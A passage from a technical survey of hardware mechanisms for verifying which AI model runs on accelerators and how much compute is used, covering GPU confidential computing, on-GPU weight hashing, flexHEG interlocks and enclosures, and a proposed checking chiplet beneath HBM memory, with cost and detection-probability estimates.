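3. When the GPU needs one of these pages, the CPU sends it with a MAC and the block's identifier.
4. The GPU uses the identifier to find the IV, checks the MAC, and writes the decrypted page to HBM.
5. When a block moves back out of HBM, its random value goes up by one, so an old encrypted copy will no longer pass.

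The IV therefore also works as a version number for data outside the package. LÆGIS stores the version numbers in a table in HBM, which it treats as if it were on the chip, so it doesn't need the hash tree that a conventional design would use to protect them. The table takes only 8 MB per memory stack. If an attacker could change HBM, the table would be exposed along with the data.

Yang and Jog tested LÆGIS in a simulator, using timings they measured on the H100 server. Across 16 programs, it ran on average 2.22 times as fast as existing confidential mode, and 3.13 times as fast at best. When the driver fetched more pages in advance, the average rose to 2.74 and the best result to 5.05. The baseline for all these figures is confidential mode, which is slower than an unprotected GPU. The simulated GPU had only 8 GB of HBM, and most of the programs were standard computing kernels. The 16 programs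 included a neural network and an attention kernel of the kind language models use, but no complete language-model service.

LÆGIS does not make up for TDX's missing freshness check. If an attacker restores a stale page in the server's ordinary memory before the CPU encrypts it for transfer, the CPU will give the old data a current IV and a valid MAC, and the GPU will accept it.

### Hashing the weights on the GPU

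The GPU's firmware measurement does not identify a model, so something else has to hash the weights. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose hashing them on the GPU that will run the model. They wrote their code for Intel GPUs and list NVIDIA and AMD hardware as future work.

Each step of an ordinary hash such as SHA-384 needs the result of the previous one, so it makes poor use of a GPU's ability to run thousands of operations at once. The scheme therefore splits the model into chunks, hashes many of them in parallel, and combines the results in a hash tree whose root identifies the whole model. With 1 MB chunks, a 100 GB model would have 100,000 chunk hashes, totaling 4.8 MB. If fine-tuning changes one chunk, the GPU needs to recompute only that chunk's hash and the hashes above it in the tree.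 The GPU can also hash a model too large for its memory by loading one chunk at a time.

The verifier's reference hash must use the same chunk size and weight layout. Servers often split a model between GPUs or convert it to a smaller number format, and either change would give a different root even if the company started from the audited file.

Spoczynski and Melara claim that their method cuts the time to hash a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they support this with general statements about speed, not a measured hashing rate. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean hashing more than 1 TB/s. Their CPU estimates are inconsistent. They say that 100 GB takes several minutes, but also that 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

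Loading model weights onto an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode might take longer than hashing them. At the 3.5 to 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured, 100 GB of weights would take 10 to 29 seconds to reach the GPU. Hashing them there at 1 TB/s would add a tenth of a second.

TDX is meant to let an outsider trust the hash. The program that requests the hash runs in a protected virtual machine, and the example code can include the result in a TDX attestation. But the GPU is outside TDX's protection unless the hardware supports TDX Connect, an Intel extension that creates a secure channel to devices such as GPUs. Spoczynski and Melara list GPU hashing as available now, and hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities that need TDX Connect. Until then, the attestation could show which program reported the hash, but not that the GPU computed it correctly.

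One of their aims is to ensure that the weights checked are the weights used. If the CPU hashes a model and then sends it to the GPU, an attacker may be able to change it on the way. Hashing the copy in GPU memory that the model will use avoids this. However, their example loader for PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, reads the model file and hashes it on the GPU, then reads the file from storage again to load the model. Storage, which their threat model treats as untrusted, could therefore return the audited weights for the first read and different weights for the second.

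### A hash at loading and a check on every read

Even a hash of the right copy describes the weights only at the moment the GPU computes the hash. A MAC with a version number, as in MGX, confirms on every read that the data is what the accelerator last wrote, but it cannot confirm that the company originally loaded the audited model.

| What happens | Hash when the model loads | Check on every read |
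|---|---|---|
| The company loads the wrong model | Detected, given a reference hash | Not detected |
| Someone changes the weights in HBM after loading, bypassing the GPU | Not detected | Detected |
| Someone restores blocks from an earlier model after loading | Not detected | Detected |
| The program in the virtual machine overwrites the weights | Not detected | Not detected |

For the regulator in the opening case, the load-time hash is the more urgent check, because loading a different model is far easier than changing HBM inside its package. It also takes much less computation. If a GPU holds 70 GB of weights and reads them at 3 TB/s to generate text, a load-time hash covers 70 GB once. A check on every read would process about 11 million GB in an hour, more than 150,000 times as much. One proposal is to do that work in a separate chip beneath the HBM.

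Repeating the hash during the run is a compromise. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that checks a running model every 30 seconds. Reading 70 GB at 3 TB/s takes about 23 milliseconds, so hashing at that speed every 30 seconds would use less than 0.1% of the GPU's time. The check could catch a lasting change to the weights, including one made by the program itself. But a company that controls the program and knows when the next hash is due can restore the audited weights just before the check and remove them afterwards.

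## The flexHEG interlock on an accelerator's data path

An attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU shows which firmware the GPU runs, and the verifier has to trust NVIDIA's closed design for everything else. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a small device that outsiders can audit between the AI chip and the rest of the world. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose it for agreements between states that have no third party they all trust. The design combines:

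- **A Guarantee Processor:** a small open-source processor that observes how the AI chip is used, checks claims about its use and signs the results.
- **An interlock:** a component through which all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip must pass. The Guarantee Processor can read this traffic and, if its rules call for it, block it.
- **A secure enclosure:** a physical barrier around the chip, its memory and the Guarantee Processor that records tampering or reacts to it.

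In the opening case, the interlock could hash the model's weights as they enter the chip and each answer as it leaves, and the Guarantee Processor could sign the hashes. The weights can enter only through the interlock, so the verifier does not have to rely on the AI chip or the company's software to report accurately what the chip received. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this as treating the accelerator as a black box. Chip makers would have less to disclose, and engineers could adapt the design to new chips more quickly.

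The traffic does not show which calculation turned the inputs into the outputs. If the company loads both the audited model and a cheaper one, the record contains both models' hashes but does not show which model produced a given answer.

The verifier also has to trust the Guarantee Processor, which is easier to inspect than a GPU because it is smaller and contains no trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers, run the same checks on all of them, and accept the result at least two agree on.

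### Four places for the interlock

Petrie and Aarne list four places where the interlock could go. The bandwidths in the table are for an H100.

| Placement | Traffic it can observe | Bandwidth to handle | Can be added to existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip's die | Potentially all of it, including memory traffic | Up to about 3 TB/s | No, needs a new chip design |
| On a separate small chip beside the die | Whatever the designers route through it | Up to about 3 TB/s | No, needs a new package |
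| Inside the HBM | Weights and working data, as the AI chip reads and writes them | About 3 TB/s | No, needs new memory stacks |
| On the network | Data exchanged with other chips or servers | 900 GB/s for NVLink, 128 GB/s for the PCIe route to the wider network | Yes |

An interlock on the die is the hardest to remove or bypass, but only the chip's manufacturer can build one in. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, expects future chips to have the checking processor on the same die. He says the original design used a separate chip because the group planned to demonstrate it with an existing NVIDIA processor. Placing the interlock at the HBM gives the closest view of the model, and a separate proposal develops that placement into a full design.

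For a first version of the interlock, Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller (NIC), the component that connects a server to the data-centre network. Modern NICs already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can handle up to 100 GB/s. Data-centre operators can also replace them, as Amazon does by fitting its own NICs to NVIDIA's NVL72, a system that links 72 GPUs.

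But the server's CPU sends the GPU its instructions without going through a NIC, so the enclosure would have to contain the CPU as well. It would then have to surround the whole server, or the whole rack in an NVL72, because the rack's GPUs exchange data over NVLink. Petrie and Aarne also describe two more networks in the NVL72, one for the internet and stored weights and one for managing the hardware. If the company replaced only the NICs that connect GPUs in different racks, it could load a cheaper model over the storage network, and the interlock would not record it.

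A NIC can also read HBM through direct memory access, which lets one device read another's memory without going through the CPU. This would let the Guarantee Processor read the weights, but the request passes through several components that a sophisticated attacker might use to return false data. NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks third-party devices from doing this, so NVIDIA would have to change that mode.

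An interlock outside the GPU package does not check what the GPU reads from its own HBM. If someone restores a stale block there, no message crosses the interlock. The enclosure therefore has to keep attackers away from the memory, whereas MGX protects memory with MACs and version numbers.

### The cost of encrypting each link

The interlock encrypts data leaving the enclosure and checks data coming in. Petrie and Aarne propose AES-GCM, the method NVIDIA uses between the CPU and GPU. Encryption adds almost no delay because the device can prepare the key-dependent stream of bits before the data arrives. It can send the authentication tag slightly after the data. If the device reused a counter value with the same key, an attacker could work out the key.

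To estimate the cost, Petrie and Aarne count operations. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, or roughly 50 operations. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so encryption would need this share of its computing power:

`share = 75 × bytes per second / (1.98 × 10^15)`

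The table also applies the formula to NVIDIA's B200, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation. Its nominal specifications are about 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1.8 TB/s over NVLink.

| Traffic | H100 bandwidth | Share of H100 | B200 bandwidth | Share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 11% | 8 TB/s | 13% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% | 1.8 TB/s | 3% |
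| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 128 GB/s | 0.2% |

The H100 results match Petrie and Aarne's, but their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the HBM bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11% again. Their result of 0.5% fits 128 GB/s, the PCIe bandwidth they give elsewhere.

The HBM share is slightly higher on the B200 because its memory bandwidth grew faster than its computing power. If that trend continues, encrypting memory traffic will take a growing share of each new chip.

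These percentages are only a rough guide to the extra circuitry and power, since a real interlock would use dedicated encryption hardware. GuardNN's encryption engines, scaled up to 3 TB/s, would take up 13% of a GPU's power and 9% of its area, based on the 700 watts and 820 square millimetres that *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) uses for a GPU. The engine figures are for a 28-nanometre process, so 11% is probably too high for dedicated hardware on a modern chip.

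For HBM, however, the estimate leaves out the counters. A link needs only a running count at each end, but for memory the interlock would have to either store a counter value for every block or compute the values from the schedule, as MGX does.

The estimate also misses the loss of bandwidth that Asad and Grunseid measured on encrypted NVLink.

### Checking a random sample of messages

If the interlock cannot keep up with all the traffic, it could authenticate a random sample. Petrie and Aarne describe the procedure for two flexHEG devices:

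1. When the devices open a connection, they privately share a key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks of data will carry a genuine tag. For example, the sender might skip a random number of blocks between 0 and 2N each time, so that on average about one block in N has a genuine tag.
3. The sender attaches something that looks like a tag to every block, so an attacker cannot tell which ones are genuine.
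4. The receiver checks a smaller random selection of the genuine tags.

Suppose the sender gives one block in 100 a genuine tag, and the receiver checks half of those. Each altered block then has a 1 in 200 chance of detection. If an attacker alters `k` blocks, the chance that none of the changes comes to light is about

`(1 − 1/200)^k`

The chance of altering blocks without detection is 99.5% for one block, 37% for 200, and 0.7% for 1,000. The method would therefore expose a company that secretly combines two training runs, because the company would have to alter many blocks. It would usually miss a single change to an important number, so Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating high-priority data such as operation counts.

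The encryption hardware also has to run constantly, or its activity would show which tags are genuine. The receiver must not react to a bad tag in a predictable way, because an attacker could then send altered blocks to a spare device and learn which changes get through. Even with these precautions, the sampled method leaves the data unencrypted, and Petrie and Aarne concede that it makes the system's security much harder to reason about.

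### Counting operations across many chips

European and American regulators have treated the number of operations used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. A company could misreport this number, for instance by claiming that 80% of a data centre answers customers' requests when the whole site is training one model, or by describing one long training run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example uses the interlocks to count every operation that could have contributed to a piece of data.

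The interlocks must first identify the devices they exchange data with, so the operator declares the network in advance. Each Guarantee Processor then creates a key for its outgoing data and sends the key, encrypted, to the approved receivers. No other device can read the data, so the declared network matches the real one. Using one key per sender makes it efficient to send the same data to many chips. But an attacker who breaks into one receiver can forge messages from every sender whose key that receiver holds. Having each sender occasionally sign with its private key would limit the damage.

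The count then works as follows:

1. The operator switches each AI chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. Each interlock creates a new session number and sets its chip's count to zero.
3. When a chip sends data, its interlock attaches a log with a separate count for every chip that contributed.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

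Petrie and Aarne give an example in which chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back:

| Step | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

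Chip A's log correctly adds up to 3,000. If each interlock kept only a single total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000.

Each log entry needs a 16-byte session number and a 12-byte count, so a log for a million chips would take about 30 MB. Sending it at 100 GB/s would take 0.3 milliseconds, a heavy burden on chips that exchange many small messages, although Petrie and Aarne consider the log small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange. Large clusters would probably need their alternative, in which some devices summarise the counts for groups of chips.

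A chip may also keep computing while it sends a long output, so the attached log can be out of date before the transfer ends. The interlock allows for this by adding a margin to the count in advance, and it stops the transfer if the chip exceeds that margin. The resulting error does not build up from chip to chip, because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding the counts.

Data from outside is harder to handle, because a company could train a model for 10^26 operations, export the weights, and load them into a new session as ordinary data with no history. The interlock therefore hashes incoming data and records the hash in the log. An auditor can inspect the data, for example by sampling it and checking that people wrote it, and later use the hash to confirm that the same data was loaded.

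Another option is to accept outside data only if its hash is old enough. The company could prove the hash's age with a public blockchain that already contains it. If each session were limited to 10^26 operations, a model that needs 10^27 would take ten sessions, with a three-month delay between them. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months or more, but ten sessions have only nine waits between them, so the total would be 27 months plus computing time.

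These totals depend on each interlock having a count of the operations its own chip performed, which it cannot measure from its position on the data path. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get this count, and suggest using performance counters, the code sent to the chip, or power use. The first two require trusting the chip to count operations or run the code correctly, so the chip can no longer be treated as a black box. NVIDIA's confidential mode also turns off the performance counters.

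An upper bound on operations, calculated from running time, would require less trust. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. For 10,000 such chips, the bound would reach 10^26 after about 116 days. It would overstate the work of a chip that spends much of its time waiting for data, and the company might object to having idle hours counted as computation.

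Even a perfect count would not identify the model or the type of work. To identify these, Petrie and Aarne want developers to declare each operation and the data it uses, which would also work for mixture-of-experts models. The checker could then test the declarations by recomputing a sample of the operations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 KB of declarations per second. For 100,000 chips, the total would be 1 GB per second, too much for every device to store its own copy, so the devices would have to share the analysis. They recommend this declaration approach as the main target for ambitious research.

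### The enclosure and state attackers

Someone who can open the enclosure can connect a cable behind the interlock or try to read the signing key. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient to support a statement about past use, provided that inspectors can examine it later. A promise about future use requires an enclosure that detects tampering at once and disables the chip before anyone can remove the controls.

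One design embeds a conductive mesh in the walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, and the device then erases its keys. It might also destroy the AI chip with excess voltage from charged capacitors, which would not require changes to the chip. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power.

Companies already sell small cryptographic processors in enclosures of this type. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated in 2024 that 2 cm of solid copper over a 700-watt GPU would keep the chip 42°C hotter than the outside surface, or at 62°C if that surface is at 20°C. A GPU can tolerate that, but newer chips produce more heat, and real enclosures also need openings for cables and coolant.

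Frequent repairs are another problem for sealed enclosures. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A sealed enclosure around many chips would need spares inside. Otherwise, technicians would have to open it regularly, which would give a dishonest company a good excuse for broken seals.

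The proposal's stated goal is an enclosure that resists even highly motivated states. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, although they could not estimate the cost per device. Dalrymple is less sure about physical protection than about software, which he thinks engineers can make free of exploitable bugs. He divides flexHEG into six smaller problems, which he says are "still not all completely solved".

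Petrie and Aarne reply that the enclosure only has to make cheating not worthwhile. Secretly opening thousands of devices for a training run would require many people and leave traces that inspectors could find. This defence is weaker in the opening case, because a company that answers requests from a handful of servers would only need to defeat the enclosures around those servers.

States could also interfere earlier, by hiding a weakness in the design or diverting AI chips before anyone fits the Guarantee Processor. Petrie and Aarne note that putting the AI chip and the Guarantee Processor on the same die would make diversion harder.

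### Deployment, prototypes and funding

Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without it in frontier AI development. The estimate has two parts:

- 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to add the hardware to all leading designs. This is a rough guess, because NVIDIA does not publish its engineering schedules.
- 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make older chips obsolete for frontier work. This comes from data on installed NVIDIA chips by the research institute Epoch AI, and assumes that the total stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slows, older chips will stay useful for longer.

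The timeline begins when a manufacturer starts serious work, so a start in October 2026 would mean displacement between mid-2030 and late 2034. That is well after the 2027 deployment that Petrie and Aarne wanted to reach the data centres planned for this decade, which is why they prefer the NIC. They think a firmware update or replacement part could be in use within two to four years if it proves easy to integrate, but call this their main uncertainty.

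The prototypes are much simpler than the full design. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept that was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The 2025 technical report mentions a prototype that measures power use at high resolution. Such a device can be attached to existing hardware, but it is not an interlock and cannot hash the weights or the answers.

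Funding has also been small for the task. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, including $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil, $1.23 million for Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers another $2 million to $10 million for a broader range of designs, prototypes and enclosures, and for attempts to break them.

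Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. An essay from IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million. This estimate is not independent, since the essay cites the flexHEG reports as its author's own work. The programme's goal would be a mature prototype tested in realistic conditions, with production left to the chip industry.

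## Guaranteeable Memory: a checking chip beneath the memory stack

Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes placing a small open-source chip, the "guarantee chiplet", beneath each HBM stack to observe the data passing between the stack and the AI chip. An interlock on the network does not record what an AI chip reads from its own memory. The chiplet would attest to what the AI chip did without relying on the main processor, or any other part of the system, being trustworthy.

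Petrie presented the idea as a poster at ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* on 19 July 2025. Only a one-paragraph abstract appears to be public. It lists three kinds of evidence the chiplet could provide: memory snapshots, records of GPU instructions, and random checks that claimed computations and data transfers are correct. It gives no circuit design, cost or measurements, and nobody appears to have published a measured prototype. The flexHEG report that Petrie and Aarne published three months earlier has more detail on how the random checks could work.

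### Inside an HBM stack

In HBM stacks up to the HBM3E generation, 8 or 12 layers of memory (DRAM) sit on a logic chip called the base die (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*). Vertical connections through the silicon carry power and signals up the stack. Very fine solder bumps at the bottom of the stack let manufacturers package the base die beside a processor (Electronic Design, *HBM4 and SPHBM4*). More than 1,000 wires connect an HBM3E stack to that processor.

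When the processor reads address 40, the request travels along those wires to the base die and up to the right DRAM layer, and the data returns the same way. Everything the processor stores in HBM or fetches from it therefore passes through a chip at the bottom of the stack. This includes a language model's weights and its cache of earlier tokens. Patel and colleagues explain that in training it also includes the activations, gradients and weight updates.

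Placing the chiplet beneath the memory also means that one design could in principle work with chips from several companies, because all leading AI accelerators use HBM, which the industry body JEDEC standardises. Petrie and Aarne add that memory is simpler than many other parts of an accelerator.

Petrie's third argument is that the chiplet's position under the memory stack makes it hard to tamper with. To bypass it, an attacker would have to get under the stack and reconnect over a thousand microscopic contacts without ruining the processor, which is far harder than swapping a network card. However, Patel and colleagues report that buyers in China already desolder HBM from GPU packages to reuse it. Those buyers only need the memory to survive, whereas a cheating company would also need the processor to work with a replacement stack. Still, the practice is a reason to keep flexHEG's secure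 enclosure around the package.

The chiplet must also be able to read the data. GuardNN and MGX encrypt it on the processor, so a chiplet under the memory would receive only ciphertext unless it had the key. NVIDIA's HBM, which most likely holds plaintext, suits Petrie's design better.

### Recomputing a declared operation

A stream of memory traffic does not reveal which calculation it belongs to. HBM moves data in fixed transactions of 32 bytes, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Reliability Extension Architecture For Cost-Effective HBM (RPI, ScaleFlux, IBM TJ Watson)*. One transaction holds sixteen 16-bit numbers, and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 such numbers takes about a million transactions. With the declarations that Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG, a check by the chiplet could go like this:

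1. The company's software declares an operation, such as multiplying two matrices. It gives the addresses of the inputs and output, their dimensions and their number format.
2. The AI chip carries out the operation, reading from HBM and writing the result back.
3. The chiplet decides at random, and in secret, whether to check it.
4. If it does, it reads the inputs and the output from memory, recomputes some or all of the output, and compares.
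5. It records the outcome in a log that it can later sign.

Suppose one row of the first matrix is (2, 3) and one column of the second is (4, 5). The matching entry of the result should be 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. If the AI chip writes 24, a MAC computed on the processor covers the wrong value, so every later read passes. The chiplet recomputes the entry, gets 23, and finds the error. None of the MAC schemes checks whether the function was computed correctly.

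The list of operations is manageable because accelerators mostly do arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Even so, Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the description language and its checks would take about 20 person-years, and that building tools to translate existing GPU programs into it would take about 4 more.

Recomputation alone doesn't detect every fraud. The company could declare operations on a cheaper model's weights, and every result would match. The chiplet would therefore also have to hash the weights at the declared addresses and compare the hashes with the audited model's. The company could also run a second job without declaring it, so the chiplet would have to look for writes that don't come from any declared operation.

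Stale data is also a problem. If someone tampers with the DRAM so that address 40 returns the old 7 instead of the 9, the AI chip and the chiplet both compute with 7 and agree. The chiplet could catch this by hashing a block when the AI chip writes it and again when a later operation reads it. Petrie's random checks on data transfers might include such hashing, but the abstract does not define them.

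A rival approach needs no new hardware under the memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes re-running part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust. But the operator has to provide access to its code, which in some futures could be among a government's most sensitive information. The chiplet would recompute inside the package, so the code and data could stay there.

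### The odds of detection

Petrie and Aarne would like the flexHEG Guarantee Processor to keep up with one streaming multiprocessor, which is one of the many identical blocks of compute circuits on a GPU. They count 192 of these on a Blackwell chip, so a checker that matches one of them can recompute about one in 192 of the chip's operations.

They do not work out the odds of detection, but the calculation is short. If the chiplet checks each operation with probability `p`, and `k` operations are false, the chance that it finds at least one is

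`P = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

For a 95% chance with `p = 1/192`, the number of false operations is

`k = ln(0.05) / ln(191/192) ≈ 574`

| False operations | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 575 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |

As a rule of thumb, the 95% point is at about `3/p` false operations. For a chip with 150 such blocks instead of 192, that would be about 450.

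How long that takes depends on the workload. Petrie and Aarne assume roughly 10 kernels per second for each accelerator, so 575 operations would take about a minute. That rate looks far too low for a chatbot. The artificial text-generation step that Asad and Grunseid built launched 181 kernels in 2.6 milliseconds, or about 70,000 per second. At that speed, 575 operations take about 8 milliseconds, a little over three steps. If the company in the opening case ran a model other than the one it declared, the chiplet would very probably detect this within the first few words of an answer.

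However, if falsifying one well-chosen operation is enough to reverse a safety filter's verdict, the company has a 99.5% chance of escaping detection each time it does so.

The formula assumes that the company cannot predict which operations the chiplet will check. If the chiplet checked every 192nd operation, the company could falsify the other 191. Timing could also reveal when an operation is being checked, because the chiplet's reads compete with the processor's for access to memory and can delay them. If the processor detects the delay before it has written its result, it can perform that one operation correctly. Making the chiplet read at a constant rate, with dummy reads when it has nothing to check, would help hide which operations it checks.

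The choices also have to be independent. Suppose the chiplet checked everything during one randomly chosen second out of every 192. Each operation would still have a 1 in 192 chance of being checked, but a company could falsify thousands of operations within one second and escape detection 191 times out of 192.

### Checking a piece of every operation

The formula also assumes that the inputs and outputs are still in memory when the chiplet needs them. If an operation takes the AI chip one millisecond, a chiplet with 1/192 of its computing power needs 192 milliseconds to repeat it. In that time, an H100's memory can transfer about 576 GB, seven times its capacity. The AI chip may therefore overwrite the inputs long before the check is finished, so the chiplet would need space to store a copy of them.

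Petrie and Aarne suggest recomputing a random portion of each result instead. When two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices are multiplied, a block of 296 rows and 296 columns contains about 1/192 of the output and depends on only 7% of the input data. Recomputing one such block lets the chiplet keep pace with the processor and check part of every operation. If the company has used different weights, nearly every entry will be wrong, and the first check will probably find an error. But a check has only about a 1 in 192 chance of catching an isolated wrong entry.

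Petrie and Aarne warn that a badly timed check could make cheating possible. Forbidding overlapping operations, which are hard to check, would avoid some of this risk but slow the developer's work.

### Results that never reach HBM

A chiplet under the memory can recompute an operation only from data that passes through HBM. Because accessing HBM is slow, programmers often fuse several steps into one kernel to keep the intermediate results in the processor's own memory. The chiplet can treat a fused kernel as one large operation, starting from the inputs in HBM and repeating the intermediate steps. This takes more computation, because even a small piece of the final output may depend on many intermediate results.

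Data left on the processor from an earlier operation is harder to handle. Petrie and Aarne note that checks become difficult when a result depends on internal state that the checker cannot read or trust. The rules could require every declared operation to start and end in HBM, but this would lose much of the speed gained from fusion.

The processor's caches are far too small for a company to hide even a 7 GB model there.

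The processor might not need to store the model at all, though. An H100 can receive at most 450 GB/s over NVLink (the quoted 900 GB/s counts both directions), so 7 GB of weights could arrive from another machine in about 16 milliseconds. If the processor used the weights as they arrived and then discarded them, it could in principle produce about 64 tokens per second without the weights entering HBM. The cache for earlier tokens would also have to stay out of HBM, so this would be easiest with short conversations. To rule it out, the verifier would need an interlock on the network links as well as the chiplet.

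A simpler trick is to compute the correct answer in HBM and send the customer a different one. To detect this, the chiplet could sign a hash of the answer in memory, and the customer could check the answer received against that hash.

### Rounding differences between honest runs

Two correct runs of the same operation can give slightly different results, because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

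A GPU divides long sums among many circuits and may combine the parts in a different order from the chiplet. Petrie and Aarne's declarations state which operation the GPU performs but not how. This keeps the language simple, but the declarations don't give the chiplet the order of the additions, so it has to accept results that are close enough to its own. Neither Petrie's paper nor Petrie and Aarne's proposes a tolerance.

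If the tolerance is too tight, the chiplet will raise false alarms about honest companies. At 70,000 operations per second, checking one in 192 means about 31 million checks a day on each chip. If normal rounding differences exceeded the tolerance once in a million checks, each chip would raise about 31 false alarms a day. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives among their design goals. Patel and colleagues describe HBM failures as the leading cause of GPU failures. Hardware faults would add more alarms, so a verifier could not treat one mismatch as proof of fraud.

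If the tolerance is too loose, a company can pass the check with lower-precision arithmetic, such as the 8-bit format in *IMMACULATE*'s example. Rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4% in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for AI, and by at most about 6% in E4M3, a common 8-bit format. A tolerance could probably distinguish the two formats, but errors partly cancel in long sums, so someone would have to test this on real models. Starting each check from the inputs stored in memory helps by stopping rounding differences from building up between layers.

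The chiplet could require an exact match if it added the numbers in the same order as the GPU. The chip maker would then have to disclose how its compute units add and round, and the GPU might have to avoid faster methods that vary the order. The chiplet would also be harder to adapt to another vendor's chips.

### Operations split across chips and stacks

Large models run on many chips, which often split a single matrix multiplication between them. In the earlier example, chip A might compute 2 × 4 = 8 while chip B computes 3 × 5 = 15. B sends the 15 to A, which adds it to 8 to get 23. The chiplet under A's memory can check the addition, but it cannot recompute the 15 because the 3 and the 5 are in B's memory.

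The chiplet under B's memory can check the 15, so the remaining question is whether A received the number B computed. Petrie and Aarne mention comparing memory logs between accelerators. B's chiplet could sign a hash of the data it checked, and A's could compare it with a hash of the data that arrived.

This doesn't work if the network does part of the calculation. Some switches add numbers in transit, so A would receive only the sum, 23. Petrie and Aarne say that such switches would need flexHEG hardware too.

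The same difficulty can arise within one package, because an accelerator usually has several HBM stacks. If the processor spreads a matrix over all of them, the chiplet under one stack may have the 2 and the 3 while the chiplet under another has the 4 and the 5. The chiplets then have to exchange data, but the existing wires run through the processor, which Petrie does not want to trust. They would need to authenticate their messages with keys the processor does not have.

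### Custom base dies

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that HBM had little or no programmable computing ability, although Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add some. The next generation, HBM4, gives designers more scope. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM* describes a 2,048-bit interface and stacks of up to 16 DRAM layers. Patel and colleagues expected a "revolutionary change" from custom base dies, which can include circuits that the memory maker's customer chooses. They named OpenAI, NVIDIA and AMD among the companies working with custom HBM, and listed ideas such as moving the memory controller off the processor and putting compute circuits under the memory.

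This is progress for Petrie's proposal, because engineers could build the checker into a logic die that the stack needs anyway and that memory traffic already passes through. An open standard for the connection between memory and processor could also help. *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Intel and AMD, proposes connecting existing HBM to the processor through a logic die that uses UCIe, a standard for links between chiplets. The design is meant to save power and money, but a checker could share that die.

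Customisation also undermines the argument that one design fits every vendor. At least one vendor has proposed a proprietary memory interface, with custom HBM as a possible use, according to slides from the memory industry conference FMS (2025). If each chip company has its own base die and interface, each will need its own version of the checker.

Petrie's chiplet is supposed to be independent of the AI chip, but a custom base die contains circuits that the AI chip's designer requested. If OpenAI has custom memory made for its own accelerators, it could be both the prover and the customer who specifies the chip under the memory. The checker would have to be a separate block that the rest of the die cannot override, and its design would have to be published.

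### Heat, space and the memory makers

The checker looks small. With 1/192 of the computing power of a 1,200-watt chip, and the same efficiency as the main processor, it would use about 6 watts. The same share of an 820-square-millimetre GPU's area is about 4 square millimetres, divided among all the stacks.

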